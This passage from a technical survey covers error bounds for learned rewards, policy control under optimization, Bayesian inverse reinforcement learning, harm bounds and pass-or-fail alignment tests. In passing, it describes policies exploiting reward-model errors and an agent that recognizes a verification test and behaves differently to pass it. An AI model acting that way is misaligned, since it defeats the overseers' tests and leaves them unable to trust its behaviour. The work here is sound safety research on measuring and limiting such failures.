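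Large errors were not always harmful. In some runs, the verifier had an outdated copy of the program and by the end underrated explanations by more than 0.3 on average. It still ranked them almost correctly, and the trained models reached true rewards of 0.875 and 0.840, about as high as with the exact verifier. This verifier would have seemed very poor if judged by a bound on its absolute error. Randomly misreading 15% of the features reduced the final reward to 0.678 in one run and 0.648 in another, but did not encourage padding.

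For the same amount of misranking, verifiers that overrated explanations did 2.3 times as much damage as those that underrated them. A second implementation gave a ratio of 3.2, but with an interval from 1.0 to 10.5. The verifier that checked only sufficiency did damage in all ten repeat runs, clearly in seven, but the damage ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 originally. The direction of the effect is therefore better established than its size. All the evidence comes from one kind of task and small models.

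### Unlimited optimization

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) considers an optimizer of unlimited power. A state of the world is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, and both the human's value function and the agent's vary continuously from 0 to 1. The agent passes a test if its value function differs from the human's by more than a set tolerance on less than a given share of sampled states. This condition is the claim from section 1. The paper proves that, for any tolerance and any share above zero, some agent passes the test but drives the world to its worst state.

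The proof starts from the human's function and adds a spike at the worst state, which makes that state the agent's highest-valued one. The spike can be narrow enough that the altered function still passes any such test. In a finite world with N equally likely states, none of them perfect, the test excludes every such agent only if it tolerates disagreement on fewer than one state in N. The paper's example is a railway junction with four settings, one of which makes two trains crash. An agent can agree with people about the other three settings and still assign the highest value to the crash.

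The theorem shows that such functions exist, not that training is likely to produce them. Cross and colleagues call their construction unnatural. The density-ratio limit also shows how much optimization the disaster requires. If the spike contains 0.1% of D, a policy that always ends up there must have a density ratio of at least 1,000 and a divergence of at least 6.9 nats. Cross and colleagues recommend designs that limit optimization, such as quantilizers, which choose at random from a top share of actions. Sriraman and Block's selection rule chooses answers in the same way.

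### Repairs and their costs

The most direct repair is to freeze the optimized policy and label a sample of its outputs, as in section 6. Section 3's rules then apply to the new errors, with the same minimum sample sizes and no assumption about how far the policy moved. The developer has to pay for labels each time, and has to let the policy produce outputs before knowing whether its scores can be trusted. The new labels will also still contain the mistakes that raters share, which an optimized policy may have learned to exploit.

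Reweighting reuses the old labels, counting an answer five times if it is five times as probable under the new policy as under the old one. A developer who knows an upper bound C on this density ratio can instead keep each calibration case with probability equal to its ratio divided by C. The kept cases are independent draws from the new distribution, so the tolerance rule applies to them, provided that the policy doesn't depend on the calibration errors. If there are 1,000 cases and C = 10, about 100 remain, and the rule for α = 0.05 uses the 99th smallest error. If C is 100, only about ten remain, which is too few because the rule requires at least 59.

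To improve the reward model R̂, off-policy corrected reward modeling retrains it on the old preference pairs, giving more weight to pairs whose answers the current policy is more likely to produce. Retraining after every policy update would be ideal but takes too much compute, so *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling* retrains after every 100,000 training samples.

In a summarization test with a one-billion-parameter model, a larger reward model took the place of the human judge. Summaries from standard training won 62.9% of comparisons with reference summaries. Those from the new method won 71.4% after one retraining and 73.6% after two. Part of this gain comes from another change, which penalizes distance from the most recent policy instead of the original one. In a separate single run, this change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and adding one retraining raised it to 68.6%.

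The weights used in these tests are also far from the theoretical ones. To reduce random variation, the researchers raised each weight to the power of 0.001, so a ratio of one million becomes 1.014. It is therefore unclear how much the reweighting itself helped. The retrained R̂ is a new function, so its error bound has to be measured again.

A developer can also limit how far the policy moves, most often by subtracting from the reward a multiple λ of the KL divergence. The best policy under this penalty multiplies each answer's probability by a factor proportional to e^(R̂/λ), as Beirami and colleagues note. With rewards between 0 and 1 and λ = 0.1, the factor for the highest-scoring answer can be about 22,000 times the factor for the lowest. The penalty therefore doesn't usefully limit the density ratio. Capping the ratio directly does, but the policy then loses some of the learned reward,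 including reward from answers that really are better.

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses data to choose the cap. The method requires an older policy whose failure rate is already acceptable. It limits each answer's probability under the new policy to c times its probability under the old one, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

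In an invented example, there are three possible answers and only the third fails:

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 (fails) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old policy | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| Optimized policy | 10% | 50% | 40% |
| Capped, c = 2 | 33% | 60% | 6.7% |
| Capped, c = 1 | 50% | 45% | 5% |

With c = 2, the failing answer is still 6.7 times as probable as before, because rescaling raises the density ratio above c. A tolerance of 5% requires c = 1.

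In practice, nobody knows which answers fail, so the method estimates the failure rate from reweighted calibration cases. It starts with a small c and increases it until the estimate would exceed the tolerance. As a precaution, it counts the next case as a failure with the largest possible weight. Simply choosing the largest c that appears safe would cause the selection problem described in section 4.

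The guarantee limits the average failure rate to α plus a term that depends on how stable c is. If replacing one calibration case changes c by an average of 1%, the limit for α = 5% is just under 6%. The guarantee has no separate δ, and it requires that users' questions don't change and that the developer can compute both policies' probabilities. The exact weights take too much computation, so the experiments use approximations.

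In one of these experiments, a small language model proposed sequences in a simplified version of protein design, where some sequences are impossible. Without control, impossible sequences rose to more than 80% of the output. The method kept their share under control, and tolerances above 60% slightly improved the best designs, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. To apply the method to a learned reward, a developer could count an answer as a failure when the reward's error on it exceeds ε. The experiments did not test this, and a tolerance of 60% would be far too high for it.

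### Repeating the repair

A repaired bound covers the policy whose outputs the developer labelled, or policies within a stated distance of it. Further training moves the policy again, towards outputs that the current R̂ still scores too highly. The density ratios of successive rounds multiply, so if each round has a ratio of up to 5, the ratio over three rounds can reach 125, and a failure rate of 0.2% can become 25%. If the developer relabels after each round and again finds a rate of at most 0.2%, the failure rate after the next round is at most 1%. Each check needs about 1,500 new labels at 95% confidence, and the chance that at least one of three checks is wrong can reach 15%.

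The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that repeatedly retraining R̂ on new human feedback slows overoptimization, but that the gains shrink from round to round. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* instead updates the reward model continuously, using the policy's internal states. This may keep R̂ more accurate, but because R̂ keeps changing, there is no fixed function for a bound to describe.

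A developer can avoid further rounds by finishing the optimization first, then freezing the policy and R̂ and labelling a final sample. After that, even a change in how the system selects answers requires new labels, because a bound calibrated on the best of four answers does not cover the best of 100.

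## Bounds from a probability distribution over reward functions

Labelling a policy's outputs, the most direct repair in section 7, requires people who can score individual cases. Sometimes a developer has only demonstrations, which contain no scores, or preferences, which gave no finite error bound in section 2. Without measured errors to sort, the developer can instead assign a probability to each candidate reward function and calculate how much a policy would lose under the plausible ones.

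### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir introduced Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning in 2007. It uses three distributions:

- The prior, P(R), is the probability of each reward function before any data.
- The likelihood, P(data | R), is the probability that a person with reward R would have behaved as recorded.
- The posterior, P(R | data), is proportional to the prior times the likelihood.

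For demonstrations, the usual likelihood assumes that people choose better actions more often but not always:

P(a | s, R) = e^(βQ(s, a)) / Σ e^(βQ(s, b)), summed over all actions b

Q is the Q-value from section 6, calculated under R, and β describes the demonstrator's reliability. At β = 0 the choices are random. If two actions' Q-values differ by 1, the demonstrator picks the better one 88% of the time at β = 2 and 99% at β = 5. The likelihood of a set of demonstrations is the product of the probabilities of the recorded choices.

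The posterior also represents the ambiguity described in section 1. If two reward functions make every demonstration equally probable, the ratio of their posterior probabilities equals the ratio of their prior probabilities, no matter how many demonstrations there are.

### The value at risk of a policy

Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn the posterior into a bound on a policy's value loss. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state. They also fix the sum of the weights' absolute values at 1, because the loss would otherwise depend on the reward's arbitrary scale (section 2). The prior is uniform over such weights. The method has four steps:

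1. Draw reward functions from the posterior with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a random walk through the possible weights. At each step, the algorithm proposes a small change, works out the best behaviour under the changed reward, and accepts or rejects the change according to the likelihood. In the long run, the walk visits reward functions in proportion to their posterior probability.
2. For each sampled reward, calculate the evaluated policy's value loss as if that reward were the true one.
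3. Sort the losses.
4. Report an upper confidence limit on a high quantile, such as the 95% quantile. In finance, a quantile of losses is called the value at risk.

The last step uses the rank arithmetic of the tolerance rule in section 3, but with simulated losses instead of measured errors. In the grid experiments, Brown and Niekum run the walk for 10,000 steps, discard the first 100, and keep every 20th step after that to make the samples nearly independent, which leaves 495 samples. For the 95% quantile at 95% confidence, their formula gives the 478th smallest loss. The exact binomial rule gives the 479th, so the real confidence when using the 478th is about 94%.

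This discrepancy matters little, because δ now covers only the chance of an unlucky simulation run, which a longer run reduces without new human data. The uncertainty from having few demonstrations is in the posterior itself, where it makes the sampled rewards more varied and usually raises the high losses.

In an invented example, a delivery robot can go across a lawn, over two path cells and three grass cells, or around it, over eight path cells. A path cell costs p, a grass cell costs g, and p + g = 1. The evaluated policy goes across. Suppose that sampling gives five reward functions:

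| p | g | Cost of going across | Cost of going around | Loss from going across |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 2.6 | 3.2 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 0.3 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.8 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.9 | 0.8 | 2.1 |

The largest loss is 2.1, but with five samples it is a 95% confidence limit on only the 55% quantile. A limit on the 95% quantile requires at least 59 samples, as in section 3. In the same five samples, the other route, going around, loses at most 1.5 (in the first row), so it looks less risky.

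Brown and Niekum compare their method with a worst-case bound based on feature counts. If the demonstrator went around the lawn, the demonstration contains eight path cells and no grass cells, while the robot's route contains two path cells and three grass cells. The largest difference in any one count is 6, so the robot loses at most 6 under any weights whose absolute values sum to 1. The loss reaches 6 only if the true reward gives 1 for every path cell crossed. The example rules this out because it penalizes both kinds of cell, but the worst-case bound doesn't use that information. The bound also requires complete demonstrations from an optimal demonstrator.

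### Grid and driving experiments

The grid experiment used 200 random 9 × 9 worlds with eight kinds of terrain, γ = 0.9 and optimal demonstrations of 100 steps. The bound on the 95% value at risk averaged 0.94 after one demonstration and 0.13 after nine. No policy in these worlds can lose more than 10, because the rewards of any two cells differ by at most 1. An older bound based on Hoeffding's inequality gave 142.59 after one demonstration and 47.53 after nine, both above that maximum loss. It would need 23,146 demonstrations to reach 0.94.

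The new bound was at least as large as the true loss in 98% of the worlds. The test was favourable, however, because the experiment drew the true weights at random from the same set over which the prior was uniform, and the demonstrators behaved almost exactly as the likelihood assumed. Under these conditions, Bayes' theorem implies that a 95% bound should hold in at least about 95% of worlds. The result therefore supports the calculation, but it doesn't show that real people behave as the model assumes.

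In a driving simulation, Brown and Niekum ranked three policies on the basis of one demonstration without collisions:

| Policy | Collisions | Value-at-risk bound | Feature-count bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives safely, prefers the right lane | 0 | 0.85 | 5.51 |
| Stays on the road, ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.09 | 1.93 |
| Stays on the road, tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 2.44 | 4.11 |

The value-at-risk bound ranks the policies correctly. The feature-count bound puts the safe policy last, because the demonstrator changed lanes at random and the safe policy mostly keeps to one lane. Differences in lane use affect this bound more than collisions do, because collisions are less frequent.

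### Preferences and larger problems

Sampling is slow because each proposed reward requires solving the planning problem again. In *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) avoid this by using preferences between demonstrations. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the likelihood depends only on the total reward of each recorded demonstration, so computing it requires no planning. They train a neural network to extract features from Atari game screens, freeze it, and sample only the weights of its last layer. This lets them generate 100,000 samples in five minutes on a laptop. The samples give a high-confidence lower bound on a policy's return, but bounding the policy's loss would still require finding the best policy for each sampled reward.

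*RewardUQ* applies a similar last-layer calculation to language models, but replaces sampling with a normal distribution centred on the most probable weights. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) describes the first Bayesian method for learning from demonstrations that was trained from raw pixels. It learns a distribution over Q-values and derives the rewards from them, which is much easier than deriving Q-values from rewards. Both methods approximate the posterior. If the approximation makes the tail too thin, the value at risk is too low, and drawing more samples from the approximation doesn't correct it.

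### When to stop asking for demonstrations

A robot can use the bound to decide whether it has seen enough demonstrations. In *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022) divide the loss by the difference in return between the best policy and a random one, so that 0 means optimal and 1 means no better than random. The robot stops asking for more when the bound on the 95% value at risk of this normalised loss falls to a chosen tolerance.

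Checking a correct posterior after every demonstration is harmless, unlike choosing a claim after looking at the data (Section 4). Whenever the robot stops, the posterior probability of an excessive loss is at most 5%, so the average over all stopping points is also at most 5%. Only the simulation error accumulates over repeated checks.

In simulated grid and driving tasks, this rule almost always correctly identified whether the policy met the tolerance. It needed at least 25% fewer demonstrations than a rule that compared the policy with held-out demonstrations. For a tolerance of 0.1, older bounds based on Hoeffding's inequality would require between 1.6 and 3.7 million demonstrations. False declarations of sufficiency stayed below 5% until about 20% of the demonstrations were suboptimal.

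Trinh and colleagues then tested the rule with 11 people, at a tolerance of 0.3. The rule stopped after demonstrations in 22% of the states in the grid task and 25% in the driving task, while the two alternative rules needed between 45% and 69%. Participants gave the resulting policies average ratings of 4.31 and 4.15 out of 5, which were not significantly higher than for the alternatives. These ratings don't measure how often the policies met the tolerance.

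### Choosing what to ask

The robot can reduce the number of demonstrations it needs by choosing which states to request them for. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses the value at risk to make this choice. In Trinh and colleagues' experiments, requesting a demonstration for the state with the highest value at risk reduced the number of states needed by about 13%.

*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) shows how this rule can waste a query. Suppose the robot must choose between rewards of +2 and −2 in one state, then between +10 and −10 in the next, without knowing which action is which. With γ = 0.9, the possible loss is 11 from the first state and 10 from the second, so the rule selects the first for the query. If the robot is equally likely to start in either state, its expected loss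 then falls from 10.5 to 9.5. Asking about the second state would have reduced it to 1.

Their method aims for a policy that loses at most η with posterior probability at least 1 − α (the paper writes ε and δ). In each state, it compares the policy's action with each alternative, which may be no better, slightly better, or better by at least η(1 − γ). It requests the demonstration expected to give the most information about which of these holds. The robot can stop requesting demonstrations once some policy meets the target.

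With S states and A actions, the expected number of queries before that point is at most

4 ln 3 × A³(A − 1)⁴S² / ( α(1 − e^(−β(1 − γ)η))² )

The proof shows that until the target is met, some query gives at least a minimum expected amount of information. Since the initial uncertainty is finite, the process must end. However, the formula isn't useful for setting a query budget. For a 10 × 10 grid with five actions, β = 4, γ = 0.9 and η = α = 0.1, it gives about nine trillion queries. In the experiment with these settings, a version of the method that gives more weight to frequently visited states met the target within 50 queries. Bajgar and colleagues don't claim that the bound is tight. It is mainly useful for showing that the method cannot get stuck on an uninformative query, as an earlier method did in their tests. In another grid, where the robot could start anywhere, the value-at-risk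 rule did about as well as the new one.

### A bound on the probability of harm

A system may be uncertain about how the world works or what counts as harm, as well as about the reward. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) considers a set of theories, each of which gives a probability of harm for any proposed action. One theory is correct, but the system doesn't know which. Averaging the estimates can give a lower probability of harm than the correct theory does, while always taking the highest estimate lets the least plausible theory block every action. The paper's bound takes the highest estimate among theories that are still plausible.

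One theorem applies to the theory for which posterior probability times probability of harm is largest. If the data are independent draws, then with enough of them that theory's estimate is at least as high as the true probability of harm. The theorem doesn't give the amount of data needed.

A second theorem allows any kind of data. Its method ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps a theory if its probability is at least a fixed fraction, the cutoff, of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. If the cutoff is below δ times the true theory's prior probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is never dropped, so the highest estimate among the kept theories is never too low. The proof resembles that of the DKW inequality in section 3. The reciprocal of the true theory's posterior probability does not increase on average as data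 arrive, so the chance that this posterior ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ.

This protection can be expensive. Suppose that five theories start with equal priors and now have these probabilities:

| Posterior probability | 50% | 30% | 15% | 4% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated probability of harm | 0.1% | 0.2% | 3% | 40% | 90% |

For 95% confidence, the cutoff must be just below 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01. This keeps all five theories and gives a bound of 90%. A cutoff of 0.05 keeps only the first three and lowers the bound to 3%, but the theorem then guarantees only confidence levels below 75%.

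Bengio and colleagues found the same trade-off in a simulation where an agent chose among ten actions and a reward that was too high caused an explosion. A low cutoff blocked almost every action, while a high cutoff blocked so few that explosions were frequent. With high cutoffs, the bound usually underestimated the danger of actions with a 50% chance of causing harm, although it overestimated the danger of many safer ones.

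The harm bound has an advantage over the value at risk. Suppose that the prior gives 3% to reward functions under which a policy is disastrous, and the demonstrations provide no evidence about them. Their posterior probability stays at 3%, so a 95% value at risk leaves them out. If one of them is the true reward, that bound is false every time. A harm bound with a small enough cutoff would keep such a theory, though it still fails if the true theory has a prior of zero. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a predictor that could block harmful actions, accordingly states its safety guarantee relative to the posterior. The posterior can be wrong if the set of theories is inadequate, the data are too few or the prior is bad.

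### Two guarantees and their assumptions

| | Bound from held-out errors | Value at risk from a posterior |
|---|---|---|
| Human data | Scores for individual cases | Demonstrations or preferences |
| Must be correct | The labels, and the match between calibration cases and future ones | The prior, the features and the model of human behaviour |
| What δ covers | An unlucky calibration set | An unlucky simulation |
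| After the policy changes | New labels, or a limit on the change | A new calculation, without new human data |

The last row shows an advantage of the posterior. A developer can optimize a policy to reduce its value at risk, as Brown and Niekum do in a small example, and then check it on freshly sampled reward functions. But if the model of the demonstrator is wrong, the fresh samples are wrong in the same way as the original ones.

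In an invented example, a cleaning robot learns from watching a person. A strong cleaner saves effort worth 0.3 in reward but damages the floor, which reduces the reward by x. The person discovers the damage a day later. A mild cleaner neither saves effort nor damages the floor. On careful judgment, x is 0.9, so each use of the strong cleaner loses 0.6. The person never thinks about the damage while cleaning, so with β = 10 they use the strong cleaner about 95% of the time.

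The robot sees 19 uses of the strong cleaner and one of the mild one. It gives equal prior probability to x = 0, 0.1, ..., 1 and assumes that the person takes the damage into account. The posterior is then 62% for x = 0, 35% for x = 0.1 and 2% for x = 0.2. The strong cleaner is the worse choice only if x exceeds 0.3, which has a posterior probability of less than one in a billion, so the value at risk of always using it is zero even at the 99.9999% quantile. More demonstrations of the same kind would make the robot more confident. With the right model, the demonstrations would carry no information about x, so the posterior would equal the prior and the 95% value at risk would be 0.7, which is above the true loss.

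*Human irrationality* (2021) reports this kind of failure in simulations, including a driving task in which the human was short-sighted but the learner assumed otherwise. Knowing the type of irrationality often improved inference greatly, even when the learner had the wrong value for its strength.

An error in β alone can be less serious. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that an expert who is more or less random than assumed looks like one with a rescaled reward, which has the same best policy. But Brown and Niekum fix the scale of the reward, so their method cannot compensate for a wrong β by rescaling the reward. When 20% of the demonstrator's actions were random, values of β above 1 and up to 10 gave accurate bounds, but β = 50 often gave bounds below the true loss because the method treated random actions as deliberate.

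Researchers disagree about how much small errors in the model matter. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, conclude that a very mild error can lead to a very large error in the reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, also construct such cases but consider them contrived. They prove that the expected squared error in the reward's parameters is at most proportional to the KL divergence between the real and assumed behaviour, provided that each action's probability varies regularly enough with the parameters. Their experiments, some with human data, support this. The theorem doesn't cover the cleaning example, because a person who ignores the damage behaves the same however heavily the reward penalises it.

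Behaviour alone cannot reveal the mistake in that example. A careless person who would mind the damage and a careful person who wouldn't both use the strong cleaner 95% of the time, so the wrong model predicts new demonstrations perfectly. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann's 2018 proof that it is generally impossible to infer both a person's reward and a model of their behaviour from what they do. The developer needs other evidence, such as the person's considered score for a damaged floor. One such score would show that the damage lowers the reward by 0.9, a value that has almost no probability under the robot's posterior.

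## Using the bound in a pass-or-fail test of an agent

A developer deciding whether to release an agent needs a yes or a no. A test that gives one can go wrong in two ways: a false pass accepts an agent that exceeds the tolerance, and a false fail rejects an agent that meets it. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown and colleagues look for the shortest test T that keeps both errors rare. With their tolerance renamed η, T should contain as few questions as possible while satisfying

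- Pr[ agent passes T ] ≤ δ_fp for every agent whose value loss exceeds η in some state;
- Pr[ agent fails T ] ≤ δ_ff for every agent whose value loss is at most η in every state.

The limit on false passes, δ_fp, corresponds to the δ in earlier sections, because a false pass is a false claim that the evidence happened to support. The earlier calculations did not limit false fails.

If a single failure rate separates good agents from bad ones, a test that relies on random samples cannot keep both the chance of failing a good agent and the chance of passing a bad one small. Suppose an agent with a failure rate of exactly 1% had to pass at least 95% of the time, and one with a rate of 1.001% at most 5% of the time. The two agents produce almost the same samples, so they pass almost equally often. The tester therefore has to choose two failure rates, a higher one at which agents must rarely pass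 and a lower one at which they must rarely fail. An agent whose rate is between the two may get either result.

### What strictness costs

Suppose a developer wants to certify, with 95% confidence, that at most 1% of an agent's answers are failures, and people judge 1,000 answers. The tolerance rule in section 3 allows at most four failures. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the developer's limit, averages five failures and passes only 44% of the time. With 3,000 answers, the rule allows 20 failures, and the same agent passes 92% of the time.

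| True failure rate | Chance of passing: 1,000 answers, at most 4 failures | Chance of passing: 3,000 answers, at most 20 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.6% | almost 100% |
| 0.2% | 95% | almost 100% |
| 0.5% | 44% | 92% |
| 0.8% | 10% | 24% |
| 1% | 2.9% | 3.5% |

The shortest valid test, which requires 299 answers with no failures, passes an agent with a 0.5% failure rate only 22% of the time. An agent would need a failure rate below about one in 5,800 to have a 95% chance of passing.

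A test's power is the chance that it passes an agent that deserves to pass. Low power also makes false passes more likely, because a developer whose good agent fails will want to try again. If an agent with a failure rate of exactly 1% takes the 1,000-answer test ten times, with fresh answers each time, it has a 25% chance of passing at least once.

A power calculation gives the number of answers in advance. If p₀ is the tolerated failure rate and p₁ the rate at which the agent should usually pass, the usual approximation is

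n ≈ [ ( z₁√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂√(p₁(1 − p₁)) ) / (p₀ − p₁) ]²

where z₁ is 1.645 for 5% false passes and z₂ is 1.28 for 10% false fails. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), a paper on testing AI systems under the conditions they are meant for, plans its tests in this way and takes a p₁ of half p₀ as its example. For p₀ = 1% and p₁ = 0.5%, the formula gives about 2,600 answers. If the agent's true rate is 0.8%, it gives about 19,300. A developer can thus save a great deal of labelling by first improving the agent until it is well inside the tolerance.

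A developer can also compare how probable a test result is for a good model and for a bad one. AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A result with no failures on that many prompts is 0.07 times as probable for a model that fails 1% of the time as for one that fails 0.5% of the time, which is fairly strong evidence for the better model. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives a ratio of 0.77 for failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, so the same result is very little evidence for the better model at those rates.

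Questions that bad models fail much more often than good ones give more evidence per attempt than random prompts. In an illustration by Kaur, a procedure provokes a failure in 90% of attempts on bad models and 10% on good ones. One attempt without a failure then gives as much evidence as about 4,400 random prompts without a failure, if bad models fail on 0.1% of random prompts and good ones on 0.05%. A procedure that provokes a failure in 90% of attempts on both kinds of model gives no evidence. To use such a procedure, a developer would have to know both percentages, which requires trying it on models already known to be good or bad.

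### Tests that choose their questions

Brown and colleagues choose the questions from the reward function itself. They first prove that a tester who can only watch an agent's actions will never achieve δ_fp = 0. In a given state, an agent might choose a bad action 1% of the time. It would still answer 100 questions about that state correctly with a probability of 37%, and no finite number of correct answers shows that the rate is zero. (A tester who can read the agent's action probabilities doesn't have this problem, and in a finite world needs to read them only once per state.)

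Exact tests are possible if the agent is rational, meaning that it always acts optimally for some reward function R′, and if R and R′ are weighted sums of the same known features. In each state, comparing an action that is optimal under R with one that is not gives an inequality on the weights of R′. If the weights satisfy every inequality, all of the agent's behaviour is optimal under R. Many of the inequalities follow from others, so the tester can drop them.

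In one example, a robot on an island earns 50 for reaching a goal, loses 1 for each land cell and loses 50 for each water cell. Two questions are enough to test its alignment: whether it prefers reaching the goal to crossing more land, and whether it prefers land to water. If the assumptions hold, no misaligned robot can answer both correctly. However, the inequalities can be too strict. If two actions tie for best under R, R′ must favour both over every worse action, even though an agent that favours only one of them would also behave optimally.

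When an agent reveals only its actions, Brown and colleagues use rules of thumb to pick the states to ask about. A test built this way never fails an aligned agent but can pass a misaligned one. On random grid worlds, the test was most accurate when they asked about states along a few especially informative paths, and misaligned agents then passed only occasionally.

The paper also describes a test that covers every environment with the same states and the same R. The test uses Lemma 2 from section 6, which guarantees that the agent loses at most η if R′ is within e = η(1 − γ)/2 of R in every state. The tester scales both rewards to run from 0 to 1 and builds two artificial environments. In each state, the agent can either stay there forever or take a gamble that leads to the best state with probability p and to the worst state otherwise.

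With γ = 0.99 and η = 10, e is 0.05. For a state with a true reward of 0.6, the test works like this:

1. In one environment, p is 0.55. An aligned agent stays, which shows that R′ is at least 0.55 in this state.
2. In the other, p is 0.65. An aligned agent gambles, which shows that R′ is at most 0.65.

If the agent gives the right answer in every state of both environments, then R′ is within 0.05 of R everywhere, and Lemma 2 limits the loss to 10.

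The paper counts this as two questions, but each requires a complete policy. With 1,000 states, the agent makes 1,996 choices, two for every state except the best and the worst. The tester must also know R exactly and be able to build any environment and read the whole policy. The agent must have the same reward function during the test as afterwards, so an agent that recognizes the test and behaves differently in it can pass. The proof also divides by the range of R′, so it excludes an agent indifferent between all states. Such an agent could pass by breaking ties in the right way.

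The test prevents false passes under these assumptions but does not limit false fails. An agent that misjudges only one state, by 0.08, fails even though it can lose at most 0.08/(1 − γ) = 8, which is within the tolerance of 10.

A tester who has only a learned reward R̂ must divide the margin of 0.05 between the error in R̂ and the difference between R′ and R̂. If R̂ is within 0.03 of R in every state, gambles with a margin of 0.02 around R̂ still keep R′ within 0.05 of R. If R̂ can be off by 0.12, as in the running example, no margin remains for the gambles. A quantile bound is not enough either (section 6).

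### The driving experiments

In a driving simulator, Brown and colleagues dropped the assumption that the tester can write R down. A simulated person with a hidden reward function answered questions, each a comparison of two short drives. The method then removed repeated questions, those whose two drives differed in estimated value by less than η, and those whose answers followed from the rest. An agent passed if it agreed with the person on every remaining question.

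The researchers repeated this with ten hidden reward functions and various tolerances. The best tests classified every agent correctly, and one needed only six of the 100 original questions. Collecting more than 50 comparisons brought little improvement. But the researchers counted an agent as aligned if it agreed with the hidden reward on all suitable questions from a pool of more than 1,000. The results therefore show that six questions can predict the outcome of a much longer test of the same kind, but do not measure how much value the agents would lose on the road.

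In a pilot with real human labels, the best accuracy was 72%. Guessing would have been right about half the time, because the researchers had aimed for a roughly equal mix of aligned and misaligned agents. The 72% is also the highest result across many tolerances, which tends to overstate the method's accuracy. As the tolerance rose, the test had fewer questions, so false fails became rarer and false passes more common. The researchers supplied the preferences themselves and labelled an agent as aligned if its best drive looked reasonable to them. The paper calls this labelling procedure "unjustified", because a reward function can produce one sensible drive and still be wrong about situations that the drive never reaches.

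### When the learned reward marks the test

The failure counts above assume that people judge every answer. If R̂ scores the answers instead, the error bound determines the pass mark. Suppose an answer is acceptable if its true reward is at least 0.6. With ε = 0.12, an answer that R̂ scores at 0.72 or more is acceptable unless R̂'s error on it exceeds ε.

In the running example, at most 5% of errors exceed 0.12. If at most 20 of 3,000 new answers score below 0.72, at most 1% of all the agent's answers do. Together, these bounds mean that at most 6% of the agent's answers are unacceptable, with at least 90% confidence. The calibration answers must come from the agent under test, because optimization changes the failure rate (section 7).

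Scoring more answers with R̂ can reduce the 1% but not the 5%, so the test cannot establish a rate below α. Using ε = 0.27 and α = 0.01 would lower the total from 6% to 2% but raise the pass mark to 0.87. A good answer worth 0.8 would then count as a failure even if R̂ scored it with no error, and most good agents would fail.

### High-Confidence Safe RLHF

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier et al., 2025) builds such a test into the training of language models. Its method, HC-RLHF, extends an earlier one called Safe RLHF. Both methods learn two functions from human preferences, a reward for helpfulness and a cost for harmfulness, and train the model to get a high reward while keeping its average cost at or below a threshold τ.

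HC-RLHF splits the available prompts into a training part and a safety part, and then proceeds in two stages:

1. During training, it requires the average cost plus a multiple of the costs' standard deviation to stay at or below τ. This constraint is deliberately pessimistic, because a model selected through repeated checks on the training prompts tends to look safer on them than it is.
2. The trained model answers the prompts in the safety part, and the cost function scores the answers. The test computes an upper confidence limit on the average cost, which is the sample average plus t × s/√m. Here m is the number of answers, s is the standard deviation of their costs and t comes from Student's t distribution. If the limit is above the threshold, the method returns "No Solution Found" instead of the model.

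In an invented example, 4,000 answers have an average cost of −0.20 and a standard deviation of 5. With δ = 0.1, the margin is 0.10 and the upper limit is −0.10, so the model passes a test with τ = 0. If the average were −0.05, the upper limit would be 0.05 and the model would fail, although its true average cost may well be below zero. The pessimistic training is meant to make such false failures less likely.

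The theorem says that the probability of returning a model whose average cost exceeds τ is at most δ. It assumes that prompts after release come from the same distribution as before, and that the sample average is normally distributed, which is reasonable for 4,000 answers. As printed, the algorithm compares the costs with zero without first subtracting τ, so the guarantee covers only τ = 0 unless the developer adds that subtraction.

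The test can only accept or reject an agent. Prinster and colleagues contrast such methods with their own from section 7, which can also regulate a model that someone else trained.

The researchers trained three models, Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and LLaMA3.2-3B. They ran the whole procedure 30 times with the smallest model, on resampled sets of 1,000 prompts, with τ = 0 and δ = 0.1. No run returned a model that was unsafe according to the cost function. If the runs were independent, this is just enough to show with 95% confidence that the probability of returning an unsafe model is below 10%. However, every candidate passed the safety test, so the experiment does not show how often the test would reject an unsafe one.

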